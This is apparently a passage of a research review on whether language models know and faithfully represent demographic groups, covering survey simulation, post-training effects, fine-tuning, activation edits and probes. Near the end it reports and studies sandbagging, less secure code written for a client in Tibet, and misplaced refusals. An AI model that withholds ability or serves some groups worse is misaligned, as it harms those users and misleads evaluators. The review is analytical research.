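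Stating nearly even percentages can also earn a high score without any knowledge of the group. When Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and regions by how well they matched the percentages stated by OLMo-3.1-32B, Mongolia came second, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. The prompt didn't mention any country, so the researchers compared the same percentages with all 66. Mongolia ranked high because Mongolian opinion is spread almost evenly over the options.

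A completely even distribution, which amounts to an uninformed guess, has an alignment score of 0.863 with Mongolia, and OLMo has 0.888, an improvement of 0.025. For the United States, the even distribution scores 0.800 and OLMo 0.892, an improvement of 0.092. OLMo's two scores are nearly the same, but its improvement over the even distribution is almost four times as large for the United States.

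Liu and colleagues propose mixing the two distributions:

$$D = w\,D_{\text{behaviour}} + (1 - w)\,D_{\text{knowledge}}$$

They choose the weight $w$ to stay close to the stated percentages while usually ranking the model's own most likely answer first. Suppose a model states 52% yes and 48% no for the town centre but gives yes a probability of 0.1 when it answers. With $w = 0.1$, the mixture is 47.8% yes and 52.2% no. It favours no, as the model's answers do, and is only 0.07 away from the group's 55/45 split.

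Across six models and three other sets of survey questions, the mixture matched the model's most likely answer 95.6% of the time, compared with 71.6% for the stated percentages. The distance from human opinion rose from 0.288 to 0.338. With the mixture, Mongolia fell from second to tenth place for OLMo. Using the mixture makes the reporting more honest, but doesn't change the model or the answers its users get.

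The name "knowledge distribution" may also be an overstatement. For 11 countries, Liu and colleagues compared the alignment scores with the models' results on a test of everyday cultural knowledge, such as food and celebrations. Across six models and two kinds of question, scores from the token probabilities followed these results more closely than scores from the stated percentages in nine of twelve cases, though one was practically a tie. Eleven countries is a very small sample, and again the prompts named no country, but the result is a reason to be careful about using stated percentages as a direct measure of what a model knows.

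### The same models before and after post-training

Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, compared three base models with their post-trained versions. They call stating percentages *estimation* and answering as individual people *emulation*. Their 59 questions, each with four options, came from a 2019 Pew survey on economic issues. The models answered for Americans in general and for six groups: Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and people with high incomes.

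For emulation, a base model continued the transcript of an interview in which the participant had already said, for example, that they were a Democrat. A post-trained model was instructed to answer as a person with that attribute. Neither model saw the answer options. Each answered every question 100 times in its own words, and another language model matched these answers to the options. In a check on 200 cases, its matches agreed with a human annotator's 74% of the time. Free answers avoid a known problem with using token probabilities, where models may favour an option because of its letter or position.

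The table gives the average total variation distance from the human answers. Splitting the answers evenly would score 0.271.

| Model | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.236 | 0.213 | 0.263 | 0.458 |
| Olmo-3 7B | 0.278 | 0.285 | 0.248 | 0.372 |
| Olmo-3 32B | 0.223 | 0.185 | 0.274 | 0.427 |

Post-training made the two larger models somewhat better at stating percentages and all three much worse at answering as members of the group. The post-trained Qwen3-14B's error is 0.245 higher when it emulates people than when it estimates their answers, compared with 0.027 higher for its base model. At least in these models, the gap between the two tasks is mostly absent before post-training.

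The gap was reversed in the smallest base model, Olmo-3 7B, which was closer to human opinion when it spoke as individual people (0.248) than when it stated percentages (0.278). Its stated percentages were slightly worse than an even split. A researcher who took them as the limit of the model's ability would have underestimated it.

The base models were not especially good at emulating answers. Their answers beat an even split in only 11 of 21 comparisons by total variation distance, but in 20 of 21 by Wasserstein distance, which means their wrong answers were usually near the right ones. The other language model also couldn't match 13% to 21% of their answers to any option.

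Grief-Albert and colleagues also measured the distances between the six groups. Base models compressed the differences to about 70% of their real size, while post-trained models roughly doubled them. Some of the doubling may be stereotyping, but a model can also exaggerate differences without stereotyping. Suppose one group splits 55/45 on a question and another splits 45/55. The real distance between them is 0.10. If a model always gives each group's majority answer, the distance becomes 1, even though the model is right about both majorities.

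### Models that cannot flip a coin

The problem extends beyond human groups to random choices that involve no people. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model asked 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100 chose 42 in 78% of cases. When asked to flip a coin, it said heads 85% of the time. When told not to pick 42, it picked 37 in about half of cases. Models from five other families also favoured particular numbers.

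*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested how well 11 models could sample from 15 probability distributions. When a model had to produce 1,000 numbers in a single response, the median model passed the statistical test for 7% of the distributions. When it had to produce each number in a separate conversation, 10 of the 11 models passed for none.

Matching a group's proportions is harder when each answer comes from a separate conversation. A model that writes 30 answers in a row can adjust as it goes, for example by answering "no" after 20 yeses. In a new conversation, it has no access to its earlier answers, so the right proportions can only come from the probabilities it gives each token. To represent the group on the town centre, the model would have to give "yes" a probability of very nearly 0.55 every time.

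Models' lack of randomness explains the result of the coin experiment by Meister and colleagues, where nothing was missing from the prompt, and survey answers that are much too concentrated. It could also explain some of the cases in which a model's answer differs from the option it states as most common, because a model with a favourite letter might choose "B" whatever "B" stands for. But a preference for certain letters can't be the whole explanation, because the post-trained models in *Emulate or Estimate?* had no letters to choose from and their answers were still extremely repetitive. Their responses to a question shared between 8 and 14 times as many two-word phrases as the base models' responses did.

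The failure also depends on how the model draws its answers. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that powerful models can produce fairly good random numbers if they run a program or work through a random-number algorithm step by step. Such an algorithm needs a starting value, called a seed, and a model that always uses the same seed will always get the same number. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a prompt that has a model do this kind of arithmetic without an outside program. A simpler solution, which Meister and colleagues recommend, is to have the model state the percentages and let ordinary software draw the answers.

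### How post-training narrows the answers

Random-number tests on post-trained models can't show whether post-training caused the problem. Hu, Baumann and colleagues compared many more pairs of models than Grief-Albert and colleagues did. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets of human answers, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and economic choices, from people in more than 130 countries. They score a model by how much it improves on an even split:

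$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{TVD}(P, Q)}{\mathrm{TVD}(P, U)}\right)$$

Here $U$ is the even split, so a perfect prediction scores 100 and an even split scores 0. On the question about the town centre, the even split's distance is 0.05, so the model that gives 52/48 would score 40 and the one that always answers yes would score −800. To avoid such extreme values, Hu and colleagues instead divide by the even split's average distance over the whole dataset. If that average were 0.25, the two models would score 88 and −80.

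In 13 pairs of base and post-trained models, the effect of post-training depended almost entirely on how much people disagreed. Where people mostly agreed, post-training raised scores by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew and disappeared at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, roughly a 76/24 split on a yes-or-no question. On more divided questions, such as one that splits a group 55/45, post-training lowered scores.

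The usual explanation involves the Kullback-Leibler divergence. A base model $q$ learns to predict text written by people, whose distribution is $p$, and its training reduces $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$. This becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to something that people often write, so the model learns to cover the whole range of what people write. Later training with human ratings in effect reduces $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is a distribution that favours highly rated answers. This divergence is large if the model writes things that raters dislike, but leaving out one of several good answers increases it relatively little, so a model can do well by repeating a single answer.

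Hu and colleagues also tried to separate the benefits of post-training from the harm. They estimate that it added 6.46 points directly, probably because the models became better at following instructions, and took away 1.74 points by making their distributions less spread out. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because it is partly between how one model answers and what another states. They used token probabilities for base models but stated percentages for post-trained ones, after checking that post-trained models did better that way.

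Grief-Albert and colleagues offer a more specific account, in which post-training teaches a model to speak as one helpful assistant. When the model answers as a Democrat, it may therefore be playing an assistant who is playing a Democrat, and one character's idea of a Democrat would vary less than real Democrats do. This account would also explain why post-trained models are good at stating percentages, since assistants answer factual questions of that sort. The simpler alternative is that post-training reduces variety in everything, with no character involved. The preference for 42 when asked for a random number seems to favour the simpler account, though a person might well have a favourite too. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest looking for the stage of training at which the variety disappears, and checking whether a model's answers for different groups pass through the same internal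 representations.

### Is the model unwilling?

By the Codex test, a model is misaligned if it gives a group's majority answer every time when it could produce a fair sample of the group's answers and could tell that the user wanted one. A model with access to a random-number program can arguably produce such a sample. But it would also fail the test if asked to simulate coin flips, so its failure is not evidence of its disposition towards the group.

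It's also not clear that users in these experiments were asking for a fair sample, since Liu and colleagues asked for an answer from "a typical respondent". Someone who knew that 55% of a town wanted to ban cars could reasonably say yes every time they were asked whether a typical resident wants the ban. A model should follow the majority or match the spread of views depending on the rule chosen for the group, and the prompt didn't specify a rule. This ambiguity can't fully explain the results, because a model following the majority as it understood it would pick the option it states as most common, and the models didn't do so on 37% of the questions.

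A clearer request doesn't seem to solve the problem either. Grief-Albert and colleagues asked three post-trained models to answer for Americans in general and to "reflect the full range of American opinion". All three models' answers were farther from the poll (0.447, 0.290 and 0.429) than an even split would have been (0.251). If the models had only misunderstood the request, this instruction should have helped more. They may have understood it but been unable to follow it, because each answer came from a separate conversation.

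If a model is unwilling to answer as a particular group, the gap between estimation and emulation should be larger for that group than for others. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that the gap, averaged over the three post-trained models, was 0.22 for very conservative people and 0.12 for very liberal people. This difference could arise without any resistance to speaking as conservatives, because very conservative people were more divided on these economic questions. An even split was closer to their answers (0.235) than to those of very liberal people (0.343). A model that gives the same answer every time will have a larger error for a divided group than for a united one. The gap was larger still for people with high incomes, at 0.26, and they were also quite divided. A fair comparison would need groups or questions chosen so that the groups are equally divided.

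SimBench provides the best candidate for real reluctance. Even the best models did extremely badly on datasets about manipulative personality traits and belief in conspiracy theories, often doing worse than if they had guessed an even split. Hu and colleagues suspect that post-training discourages models from representing views that developers consider undesirable. This would be a matter of disposition, because the models might well know how common such views are. But the models also did badly at predicting how funny people find jokes, which this explanation fits less well. Researchers could test the explanation by rephrasing the request, for example by asking for the results of a published study, and checking whether the stated percentages became more accurate.

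Overall, the survey evidence suggests that post-training leaves models with a general tendency to give one answer, whether the question is about coins or people. This tendency can harm some groups more than others without being directed at any of them.

### Does general capability bring knowledge of groups?

When a model states percentages, its ability to produce varied answers hardly matters, so a low score is more likely to reflect missing knowledge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest of the 45 models in SimBench, with 40.8 points out of 100, and ten models scored below an even split across the answer options. These models are now old. Grief-Albert and colleagues tested a recent model, Claude Opus 4.6. When it stated percentages, it was only 0.142 away from the Pew answers, clearly better than any of the six open models.

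Each doubling in model size raised scores by a roughly similar amount. More reasoning before answering didn't help. Across eight models, Hu and colleagues found that SimBench scores had a correlation of 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, but only 0.48 with scores on a test of competition mathematics. The exact figures are uncertain with so few models, but the pattern fits the idea that predicting people's answers depends mostly on broad knowledge.

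A generally capable model may not know a particular group well. When Hu and colleagues asked five models for the answers of a specific group instead of the whole population, every model's score fell, by between 1.27 and 4.61 points. The drop was about 10 points for groups defined by how religious they are and just over 1 point for men and women. These drops are probably larger than usual because Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differed a lot, but they still show a loss of group-specific competence that the overall score doesn't reflect.

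A model's answers can also be consistent without being right. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open models how likely various travellers were to choose each of 300 US airports as a destination. Each model's most likely destinations stabilised after a few repetitions, but they differed widely from one model to another. Llama models of three sizes shared only about a tenth of their five most likely destinations on average, and any two of them agreed on the most likely one at most 30% of the time. Switching between the smallest Llama and either of the larger ones changed the distribution more than changing the traveller's age or education did.

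Huang and colleagues had no real travel data to compare with, so they couldn't tell which model was most accurate. But the models disagreed too much for all of them to be right. If researchers had tested only one, they might have mistaken its stable percentages for knowledge. Huang and colleagues recommend naming the model when reporting any distribution it produces, since the distribution depends on the model as much as on the question.

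### Predicting a group and serving it

A planner who wants to know whether a town would accept a car ban needs an accurate estimate of support, so a model that correctly estimates a 52/48 split is useful to her even if it can't imitate a single resident. The knowledge-to-simulation gap matters much more to someone who wants to fill a simulated town with artificial residents. But an estimate can also mislead the planner. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found that models consistently overestimate how common the main opinion is within a subgroup. If a model estimated 80% support for the ban when the true figure was 55%, she might not consult the other 45%.

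Even a perfect estimate would leave out most of what she needs to know, including why residents answer as they do. Two residents may both oppose the ban, one because she can't walk far and the other because he owns a shop. A bus to the centre might satisfy only the first. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* finds that people can reach similar answers from different value priorities, and argues for asking about those priorities directly. It also warns against inferring values from which of a model's responses people prefer, since people may like a response for reasons unrelated to its values.

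*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) cautions that a good score on such a survey doesn't make a model's answers morally right, and that the score describes a population, not any individual in it. The models in that study could look strong on prominent values and still be weak on subjects such as trust in institutions. That weakness would be serious if a health service used such a model to plan a vaccination campaign, because people who distrust the service may ignore its advice even if the model predicts their views on religion well.

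Organisations may also use accurate predictions as a reason to stop asking people. Hu and colleagues warn that replacing human participants with simulations could deprive marginalised communities of a say in decisions that affect them. A model that reproduces a community's opinions almost perfectly could be used this way against the wishes of nearly everyone in the community. Conversely, a chatbot that correctly explains a prescription in the community's language may serve people there very well, even if it would be very bad at answering a poll on their behalf.

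## Experiments that train or edit a model with respect to a group

A model that answers a group badly may have an ability it doesn't use, and researchers can look for that ability by changing the model. If a little extra training fixes the poor answers, the model probably had the ability already and the problem was its disposition. If fixing them takes training on a lot of new material about the group, the model probably lacked competence. Editing a model's activations can be more informative than training, because the edit may contain no facts about the group.

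### How much training still counts as elicitation

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a hidden ability and a missing one can look identical before training, but they expect the difference to show in how the model learns. Suppose a model can already write in eight styles and has to find out which one a community prefers. Three examples could be enough if each rules out half of the remaining styles. If the model instead has to learn 50 unrelated facts about local clinics, and each example contains one fact at random, it needs about 225 examples on average to see every fact at least once (50 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/50)). Donoway and colleagues offer examples like these as illustrations, not as realistic accounts of how neural networks learn.

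In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), a few good demonstrations were often enough to recover an ability that researchers had hidden, even when the demonstrations covered only part of the subject. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) found that a model learned medical terms and their codes faster if it had partly encoded them before training. Fast learning is therefore some evidence of earlier knowledge, though that knowledge may be partial.

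It's hard to say where elicitation ends. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure adaptation by the length of a computer program. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score of } P \text{ with access to } \theta \geq \delta\}$$

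The program $P$ includes any training data, extra weights or prompts it uses. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested mathematics, translation and following instructions, and found that programs of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one image, were enough for strong performance on some of these tasks. Base models typically needed megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best scores, while post-trained models reached the same scores with far shorter programs. The researchers don't name a length below which adaptation is superficial, because they see no principled way to choose one. Nobody can compute the shortest program, so failing to find a short one doesn't prove that an ability is missing.

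For a model that serves a particular group, what the training examples contain matters more than their size. Roughly 25,000 words of plain English fit in 151 kilobytes, enough for a detailed guide to a small town. Training on such a guide could teach the model new facts rather than elicit what it already knew. To check for elicitation, researchers can test the model on questions that the training material doesn't help to answer. If training on gardening questions from members of G also improves the model's medical answers to them, the model must have had the medical knowledge already.

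A small amount of training can also correct a real gap in competence. A model might be able to predict what conservatives tend to think, but not recognize that a particular community is conservative until it is trained on a few examples. Its earlier mistakes about what the community wants would be a failure of competence on Christiano's definition. The examples may instead have taught the model only the expected format. Donoway and colleagues warn that models learn format early and quickly, and recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

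The improvement has to be measured on the group's own questions. If members of G send 1% of all questions, and training raises accuracy on those by 20 percentage points but leaves the rest unchanged, accuracy across all questions rises by only 0.2 points.

### Training models to speak for 13 groups

In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) adapted four post-trained models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters to 13 groups in the United States. The groups were Democrats and Republicans, men and women, and three groups each for education, income and marital status. They used three methods for each model and group, which produced 156 adapted models.

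One method was a *persona prompt*, a single line naming the group that was included with every question. Another was *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to reproduce example replies. The last was *direct preference optimization*, which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more probable relative to the other, while keeping the model close to its original behaviour.

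The training data came from the Pew survey answers in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. A language model turned each survey question into a conversational one and wrote replies arguing for each option. In each training pair, the preferred reply argued for the group's most common answer and the other argued for a different one. Zhao and colleagues used only questions on which the groups being compared had different most common answers. They gave each of those groups the same questions and the same number of pairs, from 13,500 for each gender to 28,170 for each party.

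They then tested the models on 265 new questions. For the test questions on which the groups disagreed, the table gives the share on which a model favoured its own group's most common answer and the share on which it favoured another group's.

| Method | Own group's answer | Another group's answer |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.291 | 0.291 |
| Persona prompt | 0.302 | 0.282 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.377 | 0.303 |
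| Direct preference optimization | 0.406 | 0.280 |

Preference optimization raised the match with the model's own group from 0.291 to 0.406 and lowered the match with other groups to 0.280. If the training had only pushed models towards generally popular answers, both figures should have risen. The difference between them was statistically significant in 16 of 20 combinations of model and type of group, compared with 4 for the persona prompt.

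This is good evidence that the models learned something specific to each group, but not that they knew it before this training. Naming the group in the prompt helped very little. The improvement came after training on thousands of examples of the group's opinions, and the test questions came from the same surveys as the training questions, so a model that learned a group's view on one question about guns could apply it to another. This might still count as elicitation under the Codex criteria, since it used far less data than the original training, which suggests those criteria are too loose here. It would help to repeat the experiment with 50, 500 and 5,000 pairs, and to leave whole topics out of the training.

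### Why equal training gave unequal gains

Preference optimization helped every group, but some much more than others. Democrats started ahead of Republicans and gained more, so the gap roughly doubled. Men started ahead of women, but women gained about three times as much and overtook them. These two patterns appeared in all four models. People who had never married ended ahead of the other marital groups. The orderings for education and income could be due to chance.

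If the models knew less about Republicans before this training, the same number of examples might have left them with more to learn about that party. Researchers could check this by asking the original models to state each party's most common answer. If the models were equally accurate about both parties, a difference in earlier knowledge would be a poor explanation for the unequal gains.

Members of some groups may also agree with each other more than members of other groups do. Every training pair treated the most common answer as the group's answer, even if barely more people chose it than the next one. When a group is almost evenly split, its most common answer to a new question is probably harder to predict from its answers to other questions. Zhao and colleagues did not control for how much each group's members agreed.

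Some views may also have been harder to train into the models than others. Earlier post-training tends to push models towards the opinions of liberal Americans, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that it is harder to train against this tendency. But this difficulty needn't involve any aversion to Republicans. Suppose training triples the odds of a group's answer on a question with two options. If the model gave that answer a probability of 40%, the probability rises to 67% and the model now favours it. If the probability started at 10%, it rises only to 25%, and the model still favours the other answer. Only the first change counts as a gain, even though the odds tripled in both cases.

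The results for men and women show that a lower starting score doesn't always mean a smaller gain, so starting scores can't fully explain the unequal gains. Zhao and colleagues tested none of these explanations, and they trained each model only once. They suggest comparing real groups with artificial ones made by dividing respondents at random. It would also help to keep a group's name the same while varying how divided the group is and how far its views are from the model's. Until someone runs such tests, the unequal gains show that a fixed amount of training doesn't benefit all groups equally, but they don't show that the models were less willing to represent some of them.

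### Does a model that voices a group's views serve the group?

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to put pleasing or agreeing with a user ahead of accuracy. Zhao and colleagues suspected that training a model on what a group likes to hear would affect its sycophancy more generally, so they tested the models on inputs that didn't indicate the user's group. The fine-tuned models also answered without a persona.

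Three of their seven measures used Reddit posts by people who had asked whether they were in the wrong and whom other users had judged to be so. A language model rated how strongly each reply affirmed the author, how fully it accepted the author's account and how much it hedged. The other four measures used questions with known answers:

- the accuracy lost when the user doubted the right answer or suggested a wrong one
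- the average change in accuracy across all the beliefs a user might state, including correct ones
- how often a model abandoned a correct answer after the user said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"
- the overall accuracy lost after that challenge

After preference optimization, the shifts differed by group on three of these measures: affirming the author, abandoning correct answers and losing accuracy after a challenge. Training on Democrats' answers made three of the four models affirm the posts' authors more, while training on Republicans' answers made all four affirm them less. The models trained on Democrats' answers also abandoned fewer correct answers when challenged and were less inclined to accept the author's account of events. Changes like these partly cancel out in an average. Across all 156 models, the separate shifts were typically about twice as large as the shift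 in the average score.

Supervised fine-tuning had larger side effects. It reduced hedging in all 52 models, by more than a point on a five-point scale, while preference optimization barely changed it.

Zhao and colleagues point out that a model trained on a group's views about family obligations may judge a family quarrel differently, so these results don't show that the models became more eager to please a particular group. They looked at the posts on which the two parties' models differed most in how much they affirmed the author, and found that the most similar training example was usually the same survey question for both models, with opposite preferred replies.

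Training a model to voice a group's views also does not necessarily make it disposed to serve that group. The fine-tuned models express those views to everyone. A Republican who disagrees with most Republicans still gets the majority's opinion, and one who asks about a medicine presumably wants a correct answer rather than one that reflects Republican views.

Based on Christiano's distinction between de dicto and de re, researchers could test the trained model by telling it that a new poll shows the group has changed its mind about a policy. The model should change its answer if it aims to represent the group, whatever the group thinks, but would probably keep the old one if it has only learned to favour particular policies. The training rewarded specific answers, so the model seems more likely to keep its old answer, but nobody has yet established this for these models.

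### Editing race and gender in hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models decide which job candidates to interview, a task where the candidates' group shouldn't matter. They gave the models 111 real résumés from IT workers and changed the names to signal that the candidate was Black or White, and male or female. Every prompt also contained one of four instructions not to discriminate.

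Karvonen and Marks tested four open models and found racial differences of less than 2 percentage points in interview rates when the prompt gave little context. When they added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, the difference in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed differences of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer yes or no. Asking these models to reason first removed them, but the differences returned when the prompt restricted interviews to the top 10% of candidates. Whenever clear differences appeared, they favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

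The models' written reasoning didn't reveal the problem. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, but its explanations never mentioned race or gender.

To edit the open models, Karvonen and Marks recorded activations on a separate set of artificial examples. They found the *direction* that separates, say, Black from White candidates by subtracting one group's average activations from the other's. For an activation $v$, a direction $u$ of length 1 and the midpoint $b$ between the two groups along that direction, the edit is

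$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

If the two groups average 4 and 2 along the race direction, $b$ is 3, and the edit sets every candidate's value to 3 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Karvonen and Marks made this edit for both race and gender, at every layer and every token.

The edit usually reduced the differences to less than 1 point, and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when the résumés had no names but mentioned a college. Models had favoured candidates with links to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over those with links to Georgetown or Emory. College names can signal things other than race, but the models were probably inferring race from them, because the edit came from examples that had nothing to do with colleges and still worked.

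After the edit, Mistral Small lost 0.10 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and Gemma-2 27B lost 0.48. The larger Gemma-3 model lost 1.11 points and the smaller one lost 3.71. An earlier version of the edit, which set the value along the direction to zero, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

This is stronger evidence about disposition than the results of group training. The edit gave the models no information about any candidate and no practice at reading résumés, so they must already have been able to treat the two groups nearly equally. The study had no independent record of which candidates deserved an interview, so we can't tell whether the models that treated the groups equally also judged candidates well. We also can't tell what the models' motives were, since a model that favours Black candidates despite instructions not to discriminate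 might be trying to be fair and overcorrecting. The differences between groups remained after Karvonen and Marks removed language about diversity from one company's description, which they had suspected was the cause.

Removing information about a group works only when serving people well doesn't depend on it. A health chatbot that couldn't represent a patient's sex might give worse advice about pregnancy.

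Other edits try to make a model use what it knows about a group. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the probability a model assigns to the right answer to a question about a culture in two cases: when an English prompt names the culture, and when a question in the local language only implies it. Part of the gap between them may come from the model's weaker command of the local language. *YaPO* (2026) trains a *steering vector*, a list of numbers added to a model's activations, to improve answers about particular cultures. It gave the best balance between prompts that name the culture and prompts that don't. One vector is unlikely to contain many separate facts about a culture, so it probably drew out knowledge the model already had.

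### Does a model represent the user's group?

The inept, indifferent and hostile models described earlier can give members of G exactly the same answers, but they would differ internally. An indifferent or hostile model needs some representation of who belongs to G, and a hostile one also needs to know which answer is right. Probes can look for both, though a high score on its own means little. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing a probe with two other scores:

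$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The floor is the score someone could get from simple inputs without using the model, and the ceiling is the score the full input allows. If a program that reads only a user's words scores 0.90 at guessing their education and the ceiling is 0.95, a probe that scores 0.92 covers 40% of the distance, which is much less impressive than the raw score looks. Garg re-examined four influential claims based on probes, including one that models represent their users' demographics, and found that the text alone largely explained some of them.

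When users don't state their group, models may be able to infer it only roughly. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) trained probes to identify users' demographic groups from their conversations with two small models. The best scores, out of 100, were around 40 with all the groups included and around 70 with two equally common groups, where guessing would score about 50. This makes it less likely that these models deliberately treated groups differently in ordinary conversations, though they could still have responded to a writing style common in one group.

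Even a successful probe may be detecting wording rather than group membership. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau et al., 2026) found that different cues for the same group changed models' responses in only partly overlapping ways. A probe trained on names should therefore also work on dialect or biographical details before anyone calls it a probe for the group.

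### Whether models act on what they represent

In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for a representation of a user's expertise. They subtracted a model's average activations for sentences like "I'm just starting to learn about this topic" from those for sentences written by a supposed expert. Adding the resulting direction led models to answer work-related questions in more complex language, and subtracting it led to simpler language. In a hiring task, adding it raised the share of candidates that Gemma-2-2B accepted from about 50% to 75%, while subtracting it lowered the share to 25%.

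They then added a statement of the user's gender, race or income to the questions. The internal expertise score changed with all three. For example, Gemma-2-2B had higher expertise scores for White and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian users. The reading level of the answers clearly changed only with income. In the hiring task, candidates' race and gender affected the internal scores but did not significantly change how many candidates the models accepted.

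A behavioural test would have missed these internal differences, which might affect answers in untested situations. But a representation that doesn't currently change the answers isn't evidence that the model serves anyone worse. The name "expertise" may also be too specific, because the candidates Llama-3-8B rejected often had higher scores than those it accepted. Fuentes and Mueller also report seeing no significant differences between racial or gender groups in their results for the work-related questions, so the internal differences there may be fragile.

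Information about the correct answer bears more directly on whether a model could have served someone better. In *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026), the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B's answers varied with the identity its user stated. Probes on the same model distinguished true answers from false ones 86–87% of the time, with little change across identities. This suggests that at least some of the wrong answers in experiments like the one with biographies come from how the model uses its knowledge. But recognising a correct answer is easier than producing one, so the probes don't prove that the model could have answered every question correctly for every user.

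Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, ran a similar comparison with opinions. He took 169 groups, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29 and people of a particular race and religion, and measured how far apart they were in their answers to Pew surveys and in the activations of Mistral-7B, a small base model. The correlation between the two sets of distances reached 0.63 at the best locations, after correcting for the number of locations searched. The model's activations therefore reflected fairly accurately which groups think alike, although the match was much weaker for race and religion.

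The model barely used this map. Replacing the whole identity in the prompt changed the predicted answers by less than 2% of their total error. Robbani also copied activations from one group's prompt into another's, one layer at a time. This clearly moved answers towards the first group's real opinions for only one of the six kinds of group, those defined by race and ideology. The map for these groups was among the weakest.

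A probe on Mistral-7B's activations came closer to the survey results than the model's own answers did. For groups defined by age and party, the probe's average error was 0.211 and the model's was 0.300. This gap is weak evidence that the model represented each group's opinions and failed to express them, because the probe had trained on other groups' real answers. Simply averaging those answers, without any information about the group in question, gave an error of only 0.133. The probe also recovered almost none of the ranking of groups by how much they agreed with a particular statement. Mistral-7B represented which groups are broadly similar, but apparently not in enough detail to predict how one of them would answer a given question. Its failure to use that information may therefore have done these groups very little harm.

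## Experiments that change only the group mentioned in the prompt

Some experiments measure both a model's ability and its disposition by keeping the task fixed and changing only the description of the person or organisation the model is helping. If the model solves the task for a professor but fails it for a villager, it can do the task, so the failure looks like a matter of disposition. The experiment with biographies worked this way, as did tests in which DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, wrote less secure code for a client in Tibet.

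### Four reasons for a worse answer

Chance alone can make a model seem to withhold an answer. Suppose it gets a multiple-choice question right half the time, whoever is asking. If researchers ask it once for each of two users, it will be right for exactly one of them half the time. Researchers therefore need to repeat each question or compare averages over many questions.

A drop that is too large to be luck has at least four possible explanations:

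- The model has learned a preference against the group.
- The model imitates its training text. It may talk down to a villager because people often do, or answer as the villager might.
- Developers trained the model to refuse dangerous or sensitive requests, and the description sets off a refusal when the request is harmless.
- The description makes the prompt so unusual that it disrupts the model, which was also the main worry about the buggy code in the Codex experiment.

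Disruption would mean the model had temporarily lost its ability. Imitation and misplaced refusals are dispositions, but they can harm a group without being directed against it. Researchers can't determine a model's goals from its behaviour alone, as the theorem about planners and rewards implies, but these explanations predict different results when researchers vary the prompt in other ways.

### Sandbagging and a failed replication

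In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues reported that language models gave less accurate answers to TruthfulQA questions when a biography described the user as very uneducated rather than very educated. They called this *sandbagging*, a word researchers now use more often for models that hide their abilities from evaluators. Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out that the original experiment used models that weren't public and had no baseline without a biography. Without that baseline, we can't tell whether the uneducated biography lowered accuracy or the educated one raised it.

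Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, tried to replicate the result with six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3. They gave each model 750 tasks, with no user biography, with a biography of a highly educated user and with a biography of a poorly educated one. They compared the numbers of right and wrong answers using chi-squared tests, which estimate how likely it is that chance alone would produce a difference that large.

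Accuracy fell by about one percentage point with either biography, but neither fall was statistically significant (χ² = 1.64, p = 0.20 for the highly educated user and χ² = 1.24, p = 0.27 for the poorly educated one). The models scored 0.1 points higher for the poorly educated user than for the highly educated one, also not a significant difference.

With about 4,500 answers per condition across the six models, the chi-squared test would probably have detected a three-point gap between the education levels, but it could easily have missed a gap of that size in just one model. The test also ignores that the same questions appeared in every condition, and one that accounted for this would have been more sensitive.

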